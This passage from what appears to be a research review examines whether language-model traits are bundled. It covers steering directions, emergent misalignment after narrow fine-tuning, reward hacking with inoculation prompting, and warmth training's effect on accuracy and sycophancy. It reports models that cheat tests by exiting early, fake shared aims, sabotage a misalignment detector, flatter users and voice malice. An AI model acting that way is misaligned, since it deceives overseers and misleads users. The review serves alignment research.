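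Directions can therefore overlap a good deal and still score 97%. On this definition, five directions would get that score even if every pair had a cosine of 0.3. Squaring the singular values first gives a stricter measure, on which the pair with a cosine of 0.5 scores 88%.

The gap between the two kinds of trait set is easier to interpret, because psychologists designed the Big Five to overlap little, while traits like "kind", "generous" and "helpful" overlap in meaning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an extreme case, with directions for 240 traits in three models. Four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among the directions in two of the models, and seven did in the third, Llama 3.3 70B.

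Those dimensions suggest two different relations between warmth and competence. Llama's largest dimension runs from agreeable to antagonistic and groups kindness with careful planning, with "supportive", "conscientious" and "strategic" at one end and "petty" and "impulsive" at the other. The third largest in Qwen 3 32B sets kindness against specialist knowledge, with "benevolent" and "forgiving" at one end and "callous", "specialized" and "erudite" at the other. Both dimensions describe how the model answers, not how capable it is, and Llama's may mainly separate the traits that developers encourage in an assistant from those they discourage.

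### How the method shapes the result

Overlap between directions can come from the examples researchers use to find them. Suppose a model represents kindness and talkativeness as two separate numbers, but the kind examples are also more talkative. The kind examples average (1, 0.5) and the unkind ones average (0, 0). Subtracting the averages gives a "kindness" direction of (1, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.45 with talkativeness. A regression instead fits the combination of numbers that best predicts how kind each example is. If some examples are kind but quiet, the regression can give talkativeness a weight near zero.

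Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found both nearly independent and aligned trait directions in the same model, depending on the method. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then recorded its activity as it answered other questions consistently with each character's self-description. Regression on the characters' scores gave nearly orthogonal directions for the five traits. When they instead looked for the directions along which the activity varied most, the directions for different traits tended to align. They ask whether personality in the model consists of several independent factors or one shared structure with small deviations.

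The regression directions were better at detecting traits than at steering them. They changed which statements about extraversion the model picked from a fixed list but had limited influence on what it wrote freely. Directions that seem independent may have few side effects partly because they have little effect overall.

Feng and colleagues found trait directions by subtracting averages, and several of these directions overlap heavily despite the claim that they are approximately orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", and 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless". They think these overlaps reflect stereotypes in the text the model learned from. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* finds a separate direction for each target combination of traits, so it does not assume that single traits can be added together.

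### The same trait under another persona

All these comparisons also assume that a trait has one direction in a given model. Researchers usually find trait directions while a model is in its default role as an assistant. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness changed when they were found again with the model playing other personas. The changes corresponded to differences in how steering affected behaviour and in how well the directions detected traits.

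Suppose a model's assertiveness direction when it acts as an assistant has a cosine of 0.6 with its assertiveness direction when it plays a salesman. Adding one unit of the assistant's direction while the model plays the salesman moves its activations 0.6 units along the salesman's assertiveness direction. The remaining component, with a length of 0.8 (since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1), is perpendicular to that direction and could affect other traits, including agreeableness. An experimenter might therefore separate assertiveness from agreeableness in the assistant but find them linked in the salesman.

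Some internal directions represent the same thing across contexts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a direction that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose, and that kept tracking the model's preferences as they shifted across prompts and situations. Personas may therefore use some of the same internal mechanisms to choose, even when they choose differently. But a preference isn't necessarily self-interested, because a model can prefer tasks that help other people.

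Because the link between two traits can depend on the persona a model adopts, researchers would have to find it under many personas to call the traits bundled, while a single persona in which one trait changes without the other is enough to show that they can be separated. But a developer who wants to reduce self-interest without reducing care needs the separation to hold across personas, since users can put a model into roles that nobody tested. The same caution applies to the altruism and dark-trait directions described earlier.

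### Why geometry does not settle the question

The cosine between two trait directions seems to be a poor guide to how much steering towards one trait affects the other. Feng and colleagues' "nervous" and "careless" directions have a cosine of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by only 15.4, or 18% as much. Bhandari and colleagues' extraversion and agreeableness directions had a cosine of zero, yet in Ministral the effect on the other trait was 92% of the effect on the steered one. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and judges, but the workshop study found a similar mismatch within a single project, where removing the overlap between directions hardly changed the models' behaviour.

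A cosine compares two directions at one point in the network, but later layers can combine directions that were separate there or make no use of their overlap. The cosine also depends on the examples and persona the researchers used. Orthogonal directions for care and self-interest would be a good reason to check whether the two can be controlled separately, but they could not replace the test proposed earlier, in which a steered model works for itself or for someone else.

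## Training on one narrow behaviour and watching the rest

Researchers can also test for bundling by training a model to do one thing and measuring what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write unsafe computer code and found that the models also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and it is the strongest evidence that a language model's dispositions are bundled.

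### Unsafe code and malicious answers

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that had a security flaw the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Nature Asia, summarising the version *Nature* published in January 2026, reports the effect in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave bad answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Nature Asia mentions violent advice and an answer saying that AI should enslave humanity.

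The 20% comes from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the original researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the change spread.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly malicious. Training on insecure code therefore made models broadly malicious only when the users in the examples were unaware of the flaw.

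### A villain learned from human writing

A model trained on human writing can imitate villains as well as helpful experts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning strengthens whichever characters make the training examples more probable. A character who would secretly sabotage a program would probably do other bad things too, so the model's behaviour gets worse in general. Byrnes thinks models learn decency by imitating people, and on this account they learn villainy the same way.

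Suppose a model's output is a mixture of two characters, 99% helpful programmer and 1% villain. The helpful programmer leaves a hidden flaw in 5% of programs and the villain in 80%. The villain is 16 times as likely to write a flawed program, so each flawed example multiplies the villain's odds by 16. The villain's share rises to 14% after one example, 72% after two and 98% after three. If users ask for flawed code to teach a class, both characters supply it equally often and the villain's share stays at 1%. Real training adjusts weights in small steps and does not calculate odds, but the example shows how the same code could have such different effects depending on the request.

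The calculation leaves out a careless programmer, who would also write flawed code but means no harm, so it doesn't explain why training pushes models towards malice rather than carelessness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

There is good evidence that characters of some kind are involved. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set produced broad misalignment, whereas matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. They then compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features before and after training, and narrowed them down to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

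The strongest of the ten features, called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Since a reward carries far less information than a written example, the model had probably already learned such a persona before this training.

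Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a collection used to train language models and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. But *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in the same study, text had to look like instructions and answers, or like a model's own writing, to transfer these features into bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment with four versions of the original training text, in which even the version that produced the least misalignment at the start did not prevent this effect.

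### How small a change is enough

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest case. According to Wang and colleagues, they tested models with as few as half a billion weights, and a model with 14 billion gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers were coherent. Such high coherence makes it unlikely that a judge mistook incoherent answers for misaligned ones. It also suggests that a model's character can change while much of its competence remains, though coherence is only a minimal test of competence.

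In their smallest intervention, they left the original weights alone and trained a *rank-1 adapter* on a single weight matrix. If W is the matrix and h the model's activity, the output changes from W·h to

W·h + (v·h)·u

where training chooses the two lists of numbers u and v. The adapter can therefore only add more or less of one direction, u, whatever the text is about. This resembles steering, except that training finds the direction and the text determines how strongly it applies. A single internal change can thus produce many kinds of bad behaviour.

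Models also seem to learn the broad change more easily than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* describes work in which different bad training sets led to a shared direction for general misalignment. This direction fitted the training data better and was more stable than a direction for the narrow task alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but they found no strong example.

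"Misalignment" covers more than one trait. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while amplifying a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Their main score counts malice towards people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a wish for more power alone. It can't distinguish between a model that cares less about others, one that has become more self-interested and one that actively wishes people harm. A villain usually has all three traits, so a model that became more like a villain would change in all three ways at once.

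### Replications and failures

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on the insecure code. They asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship. After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. A second model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the table shows how much lower the insecure version scored than the secure one in two training runs:

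| Model | Weights (billions) | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not reliable) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not reliable) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not reliable) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4–120 | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

Only two of the 12 models were reliably worse in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.67. If anything, larger models are more vulnerable, which counts against the idea that greater ability protects good character.

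Turner and colleagues' results with small models do not necessarily conflict with this, because their training sets included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. But reckless medical advice shows indifference to people's safety, so it is less surprising that training on it affects how models answer other questions about harming people.

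Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. When insecure code caused misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. A developer who stopped at that point would have a model that writes insecure code for unsuspecting users but does not score reliably worse on other questions. This is fairly direct evidence of separability, because the model still behaves badly on the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did not find such a model, but their result is compatible with this one because they required an equally good fit to the training examples, and stopping early gives up some of that fit. With medical advice, however, no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

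Dishonesty and malice were also partly separable. After training on insecure code, five combinations of model and run became both less truthful on a standard test and more misaligned, eight became only less truthful, and two became only more misaligned. This looks like a double dissociation, though some of the combinations that changed on only one test may have narrowly missed the threshold for a reliable change on the other.

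Misalignment seemed easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on about 120 secure ones, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the insecure examples had all been code. This suggests that good behaviours are also linked, since a few good examples on one subject can improve conduct on others.

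Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found an equally fast recovery with financial advice in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths. The model may have learned to write long answers before it learned to give good ones. This shows that learning a superficial feature of the examples can look like a change of character, though it doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result, which used different data and a different model.

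### Mistakes in arithmetic

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues measured the spread of bad traits with trait directions, which they call persona vectors. They built directions for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts) in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned models on data with various flaws. One dataset's only flaw was wrong answers to school mathematics problems, yet training on it increased all three traits.

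A wrong sum is a failure of competence, so this result suggests that models associate incompetent answers with bad character. This may be because the models can solve many such problems, and a character who knows the right answer but gives a wrong one is more likely to be a liar than a poor student. Flattery also rose, and a model that became both more flattering and more malicious would seem warmer in some ways while caring less about the user.

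The researchers could predict these shifts before training by measuring how strongly the data activated each direction. They could also reduce the shifts by subtracting the evil direction after training, but this made the models less intelligent. Adding it during training worked better. Suppose a model needs an evil reading of 3 to reproduce the bad examples. If researchers add the 3 themselves, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the reading returns to normal when they stop adding it. Anthropic reports that this prevented most of the change in character with little or no loss on a broad test of knowledge.

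This is evidence that traits which normally change together can be separated. But the direction may contain more than malice, and the tests measured what the models wrote, not whether they would give anything up for someone else.

### Cheating for a higher score

The experiments above used data that researchers had made bad on purpose. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied *reward hacking*, a fault that can arise in ordinary training, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model can write a program that exits with a "success" signal before any test has run.

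Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real ones by reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

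This experiment comes closer than any other to testing whether pursuing high scores erodes good character. But the harm seems to come from the cheating rather than from pursuing a score. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the effect in a simpler setting and reports that training on tasks designed to resist cheating reduced misalignment, even though a model that solves programming problems honestly is also pursuing a high score.

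Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found less consistent results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They compared open models that could cheat during training with models trained the same way but unable to cheat. The models that could cheat usually learned to, but misalignment rose clearly in only some of them, and in one setting the largest model became better behaved. Much of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which one small model failed 65% of the time. The version of that small model trained without the ability to cheat also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating may not explain the whole change.

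### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could weaken the link between cheating and other misbehaviour by changing the instructions during training. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell sharply. Misalignment was highest when they strictly forbade cheating. Anthropic uses the permissive instruction, a method called *inoculation prompting*, in training its Claude models.

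The two-character example suggests why a ban might backfire. If an honest programmer would defy a ban only 1% of the time, a villain is 80 times as likely to cheat as an honest programmer, rather than 16 times. With permission, an honest programmer would cheat as readily as a villain, so cheating would not be evidence of either character. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, expects giving permission to work on people too.

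Reframing has been less reliable in other experiments. *Shallow Beliefs* confirms that permission reduces misalignment. It also reports that training the model beforehand on documents meant to have the same effect did not stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, even though the model appeared to have absorbed their content. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit of permission. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked.

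Reframing can also hide a bad character instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models that seemed safe with prompts that resembled their training data. They asked models trained on ordinary insecure code to answer in the form of Python code, and told models trained on the teaching version that the user was preparing a class.

| Training | Bad answers to ordinary prompts | Bad answers to prompts resembling the training |
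|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good answers | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good answers | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' original control. GPT-4.1 did learn some malice from the teaching data, but showed it mainly when prompts mentioned a class. GPT-4o showed almost none (0.3%). The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with instructions that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Without those instructions it behaved well, but it gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest. The effect was usually weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

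These results support limited bundling. Writing flawed code and wishing people harm go together by default, probably because they go together in the text that models learn from, but a change of framing can separate them, at least in some contexts. However, giving permission also changes what the model is learning to do. A programmer who writes insecure code for a class is being helpful, and one who exploits a loophole with permission is following instructions. The experiments therefore separate a behaviour from bad character more clearly than they separate one bad motive from another. Inoculation experiments with two traits are more relevant to whether motives can be separated. Anthropic cites work by Tan and colleagues in which a model learned only one of two traits in its training data.

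### Good traits can spread too

If training a model on one fault can make it worse in general, good behaviour might generalise in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that a model trained on a narrow set of good examples became safer even in a category of harm that the examples did not cover.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, ran a larger test at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A second model received the same amount of training without these conversations. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct and reliably worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

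In another version, every conversation in the 5% was about health. That model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and it avoided cheating on 40% of impossible programming tasks, up from 14%. Training good conduct in one subject can therefore improve conduct in very different ones.

The model with the broader set of traits did not lose competence. It answered 76.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for the model without this training, and its score on a hard programming test rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. It refused requests more often, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions both models had answered.

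When Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained a model on bad medical advice, the earlier training in good traits seemed to protect it. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show that the good traits were responsible, because any long course of reinforcement learning might have done the same.

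Good traits are only loosely bundled in OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, where scores on different alignment tests correlated at 0.107 on average. This is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one test predicts little about its score on another. The 15 traits tested also include little that would show whether a model would help someone against its own interests.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the 15 traits. This produced no reliable improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. Practice with morally difficult conversations was therefore not enough to improve the model's conduct, even when combined with a reward for helpfulness.

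## Training a model to be warm and what happens to its accuracy

Rewarding traits such as honesty did not make OpenAI's model less capable. Many companies also train chatbots to be warm, which could have a different effect. People often tell white lies to spare someone's feelings, and a model that learns to sound like a supportive friend might also learn to tell them.

### Five models trained to sound like a friend

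Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's answers to add empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings while keeping the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten answers in two passes.

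Warmth here refers to a model's manner, specifically language that leads people to infer good intentions. Nothing in the training rewarded a model for serving anyone's interests.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
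| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

Overall, errors rose by 7.43 percentage points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise did not reach 10 on any test, so that range can only describe the worst cases.

The accuracy gap between the warm and original models depended on the kind of personal remark the researchers added to the question. Of the eight kinds they tried, expressions of sadness widened the gap most, to 11.9 points. Deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.24 points, while anger and happiness made no reliable difference.

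*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful. To measure it, Ibrahim and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer, for instance that the capital of France is London. Warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs. Their error rate was 11 points higher with a wrong suggestion and about 7 points higher with no suggestion. Agreeing with the user therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points, and the rest must have another cause.

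### Ruling out simpler explanations

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Most of the models had evidently kept their abilities after fine-tuning but used them less reliably in conversation.

Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and short answers contained more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 6.99 points.

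Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned the three larger models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o are less directly comparable, because the researchers had to use a lower learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, for the cold version.

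Instructing the original models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them to be warm, although accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model when the user stated a wrong belief.

The rewriting is a possible weakness, because the researchers checked only 50 of the 3,667 answers for changes in content. If GPT-4o had introduced mistakes into 1% of the answers, a random sample of 50 would have missed all of them about 60% of the time. Warm training may therefore have taught the models a few errors, but such a small share is unlikely to explain a 7-point rise.

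### The same damage without any warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the original study lacked a control model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Fine-tuning on long chats may make a model worse at short factual questions, whatever their tone. To test this, they trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection.

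Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the unaltered conversations. The two studies share three tests of factual knowledge: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. Averaged over these tests and all three models, accuracy was 66% before training, 59% after training on the unaltered conversations and 60% after training on warm versions. Making the conversations warmer therefore did not reduce average accuracy further on these tests.

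Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Uniformly warm training on this set lowered Llama's mathematics score by only 0.01 and left average accuracy on the three factual tests at 65%. They conclude that the mismatch between chats and tests causes most of the harm.

The matched set may have done less damage partly for other reasons. It was less than a third the size of the other set, and less training usually changes a model less. It also included 900 practice problems from the mathematics test's own training set and 500 from MedQA's, which could have hidden some damage. These differences make it less clear how much the matching helped, but they do not explain why unaltered conversations were as harmful as warm ones.

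### Where uniform warmth still did harm

On one test, warm training did substantial damage even with matched data. The test, MASK, compares what a model says under pressure to promote a falsehood with what it says when asked neutrally. One prompt, for example, demands a persuasive article claiming that the Moon landing was a hoax. Higher scores mean greater honesty:

| Model | Before training | Matched data, all warm | Matched data, tone chosen by task | Unaltered chats | Warm chats |
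|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

With matched data, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. Each model did better when the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Each score is based on 125 prompts and has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Qwen's drop could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all three drops were.

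This counts against the view that warmth is harmless, but it does not prove that a warm tone causes dishonesty, because Shi and colleagues did not train a model on the matched data in a neutral tone. The firm answers may also have taught the models to contradict mistaken users, so tone may not explain the whole difference. The last two columns show that the warm chats left all three models more honest than the unaltered chats did, so uniform warmth looks harmful compared with firm correction but not compared with ordinary chatbot answers.

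In a preliminary experiment with one Qwen model, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathy directly through reinforcement learning. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5 and its mathematics score did not change, but its scores for factual recall and honesty each fell by about 0.06. This experiment had no neutral control either.

### Reconciling the two studies

If fine-tuning on mismatched conversations were the whole problem, Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models should have become worse too. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why they did not:

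- **Size.** The cold control covered only the three larger models, whereas all of Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned models were small. The one model of similar size in the original study was also the only one that lost general knowledge.
- **Amount of training.** Shi and colleagues showed each model about five times as many conversations in total, at twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models.
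- **Type of question.** Shi and colleagues' versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA are multiple-choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in their own words. Picking a letter leaves little room for a comforting half-truth.
- **Room to get worse.** On Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the models already chose the user's stated opinion 94% to 96% of the time before any training.

Both studies could therefore be right about the models they tested. Heavy fine-tuning on chats may make small models less accurate whatever the tone of the chats, while training for warmth may make larger models less accurate in their free-form answers.

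The experiments that used only instructions support an effect of warmth separate from forgetting, because instructions don't change a model's weights. In Shi and colleagues' own tests, the warmth instructions from the original study lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%. The same instructions lowered Llama's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%, but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%. Some of the TriviaQA drop may be an artefact, because the scoring requires an exact match and can penalise a correct answer that is worded differently.

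Other instructions made Llama warmer with less harm to its accuracy. One called for even deeper compassion but not a chatty style. Llama sounded just as empathetic with it, but its medical reasoning score fell only to 34%. Another put accuracy first and warmth second, and raised both Llama's empathy score (from 3.47 to 3.78 out of 5) and its TruthfulQA score (from 74% to 80%). At least in this model, a somewhat warmer manner did not require less accuracy.

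Findings on emotional users also conflict. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions and found that honesty on MASK rose in all six versions of the two models they tested, while medical reasoning fell in five. The original Llama lost 14 points in medical reasoning, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. The version with warm training on matched data lost only 4. Warm training therefore did not make Llama more vulnerable to users' emotions, contrary to what Ibrahim and colleagues' results would suggest.

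To settle the dispute, researchers could train small and large models on four versions of the same answers: unaltered, cold, warm, and warm but explicit about any mistake the user has made. They would do this with both chats and matched questions, check that the rewriting had not introduced errors, and test the models with open-ended questions as well as multiple choice. If warmth reduces accuracy, models trained on either warm version should be less accurate than the other two. If fine-tuning reduces accuracy regardless of tone, all four should lose about the same amount. If only the ordinary warm version does worse, the models are learning to avoid disagreement, which often accompanies warmth in human conversation but doesn't have to.

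### A warm manner without concern

If a chatbot soothes someone who has had chest pains for weeks instead of sending them to a doctor, its manner is warm but it shows no concern for their wellbeing. A model can therefore become warmer and less beneficial to its users at the same time.

Anthropic draws the same distinction when it describes sycophancy as making people feel good in the moment at the expense of what is true or would benefit them. It says it wants Claude to speak both frankly and "from a place of genuine care".

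Anthropic has nevertheless seen signs of a trade-off. In late 2025 it gave three Claude models older conversations in which an earlier model might have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive. But all three models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1 on a separate test of long conversations, so the trade-off did not prevent a large improvement.

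Later training reduced sycophancy further. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, and that the improvement extended to other subjects. To show that the model did not become less warm, the company would also have to measure warmth.

Playing an agreeable character can also make a model more sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the largest model, the more agreeable characters tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

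But in the same nine models, the characters agreed with users less on average than the plain assistant did. Llama agreed 36% of the time as the plain assistant and averaged 5% when playing characters. An agreeable character is therefore not the only source of sycophancy, and the assistant's ordinary training may be a larger one. The questionnaire behind these ratings also combines sympathy and altruism with avoiding conflict, so it cannot show which of them makes a character agree.

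### Affection, agreement and praise inside a model

Researchers have begun to look for the internal causes of these behaviours. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used stories about characters who felt 171 different emotions to derive a direction for each emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. Activity along the "loving" direction rose just before the model replied in all eight situations they examined. In two of these, the model warned a user who had dismissed weeks of chest pains and another who had put a whole retirement fund into a cryptocurrency, so strong activity along this direction is compatible with disagreement.

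However, steering with emotion directions to suppress positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. This is evidence that warmth and sycophancy are causally linked, but the link doesn't prevent the model from telling an anxious user the truth.

Other behaviours called sycophantic seem easier to separate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. They used simple questions the models could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. If a user says 18 − 12 is 5, a model might reply that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5, which combines praise with false agreement.

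In the early layers of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Steering along the false-agreement direction changed false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, but changed neither of the other behaviours by much more than 1 point. The behaviours were less separable in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, where steering that changed praise by 38.8 points also changed another behaviour by 7.9.

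One of these comparisons is uninformative because the model almost never agreed with false claims to begin with, so suppressing true agreement could hardly reduce false agreement further. The researchers also tried harder questions, on which the model initially agreed with false claims about half the time. Steering true agreement on these questions still changed it 2.9 times as much as any other behaviour. This is better evidence that true and false agreement can be separated, though not completely.

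The praise in these experiments consisted of compliments that the researchers inserted into answers. The results therefore show that complimenting people is separable from agreeing with them, but not that a generally warm manner is. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that most excessive praise was for what users had produced rather than for the users themselves. A model can mislead a novelist by praising a weak manuscript without endorsing any false factual claim, and none of the accuracy tests above would detect this.

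There is also evidence that developers can reduce false agreement without reducing competence. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of early *attention heads* pass a user's stated opinion to the point where the model begins its answer. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Disabling these heads made the model much less sycophantic and left its factual accuracy largely intact. But if praise is as separate from agreement as Vennemeyer and colleagues found, disabling them may not reduce flattery.

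## Language models in economic games: does cooperation follow capability?

A chatbot gives up nothing by being friendly, so its friendliness doesn't show whether it would give anything up for someone else. Economic games test this more directly, and since 2025 researchers have used them to study whether models that reason better also cooperate more. The first results suggested that they cooperate less, but results from 2026 do not support any general rule.

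### The first reasoning models

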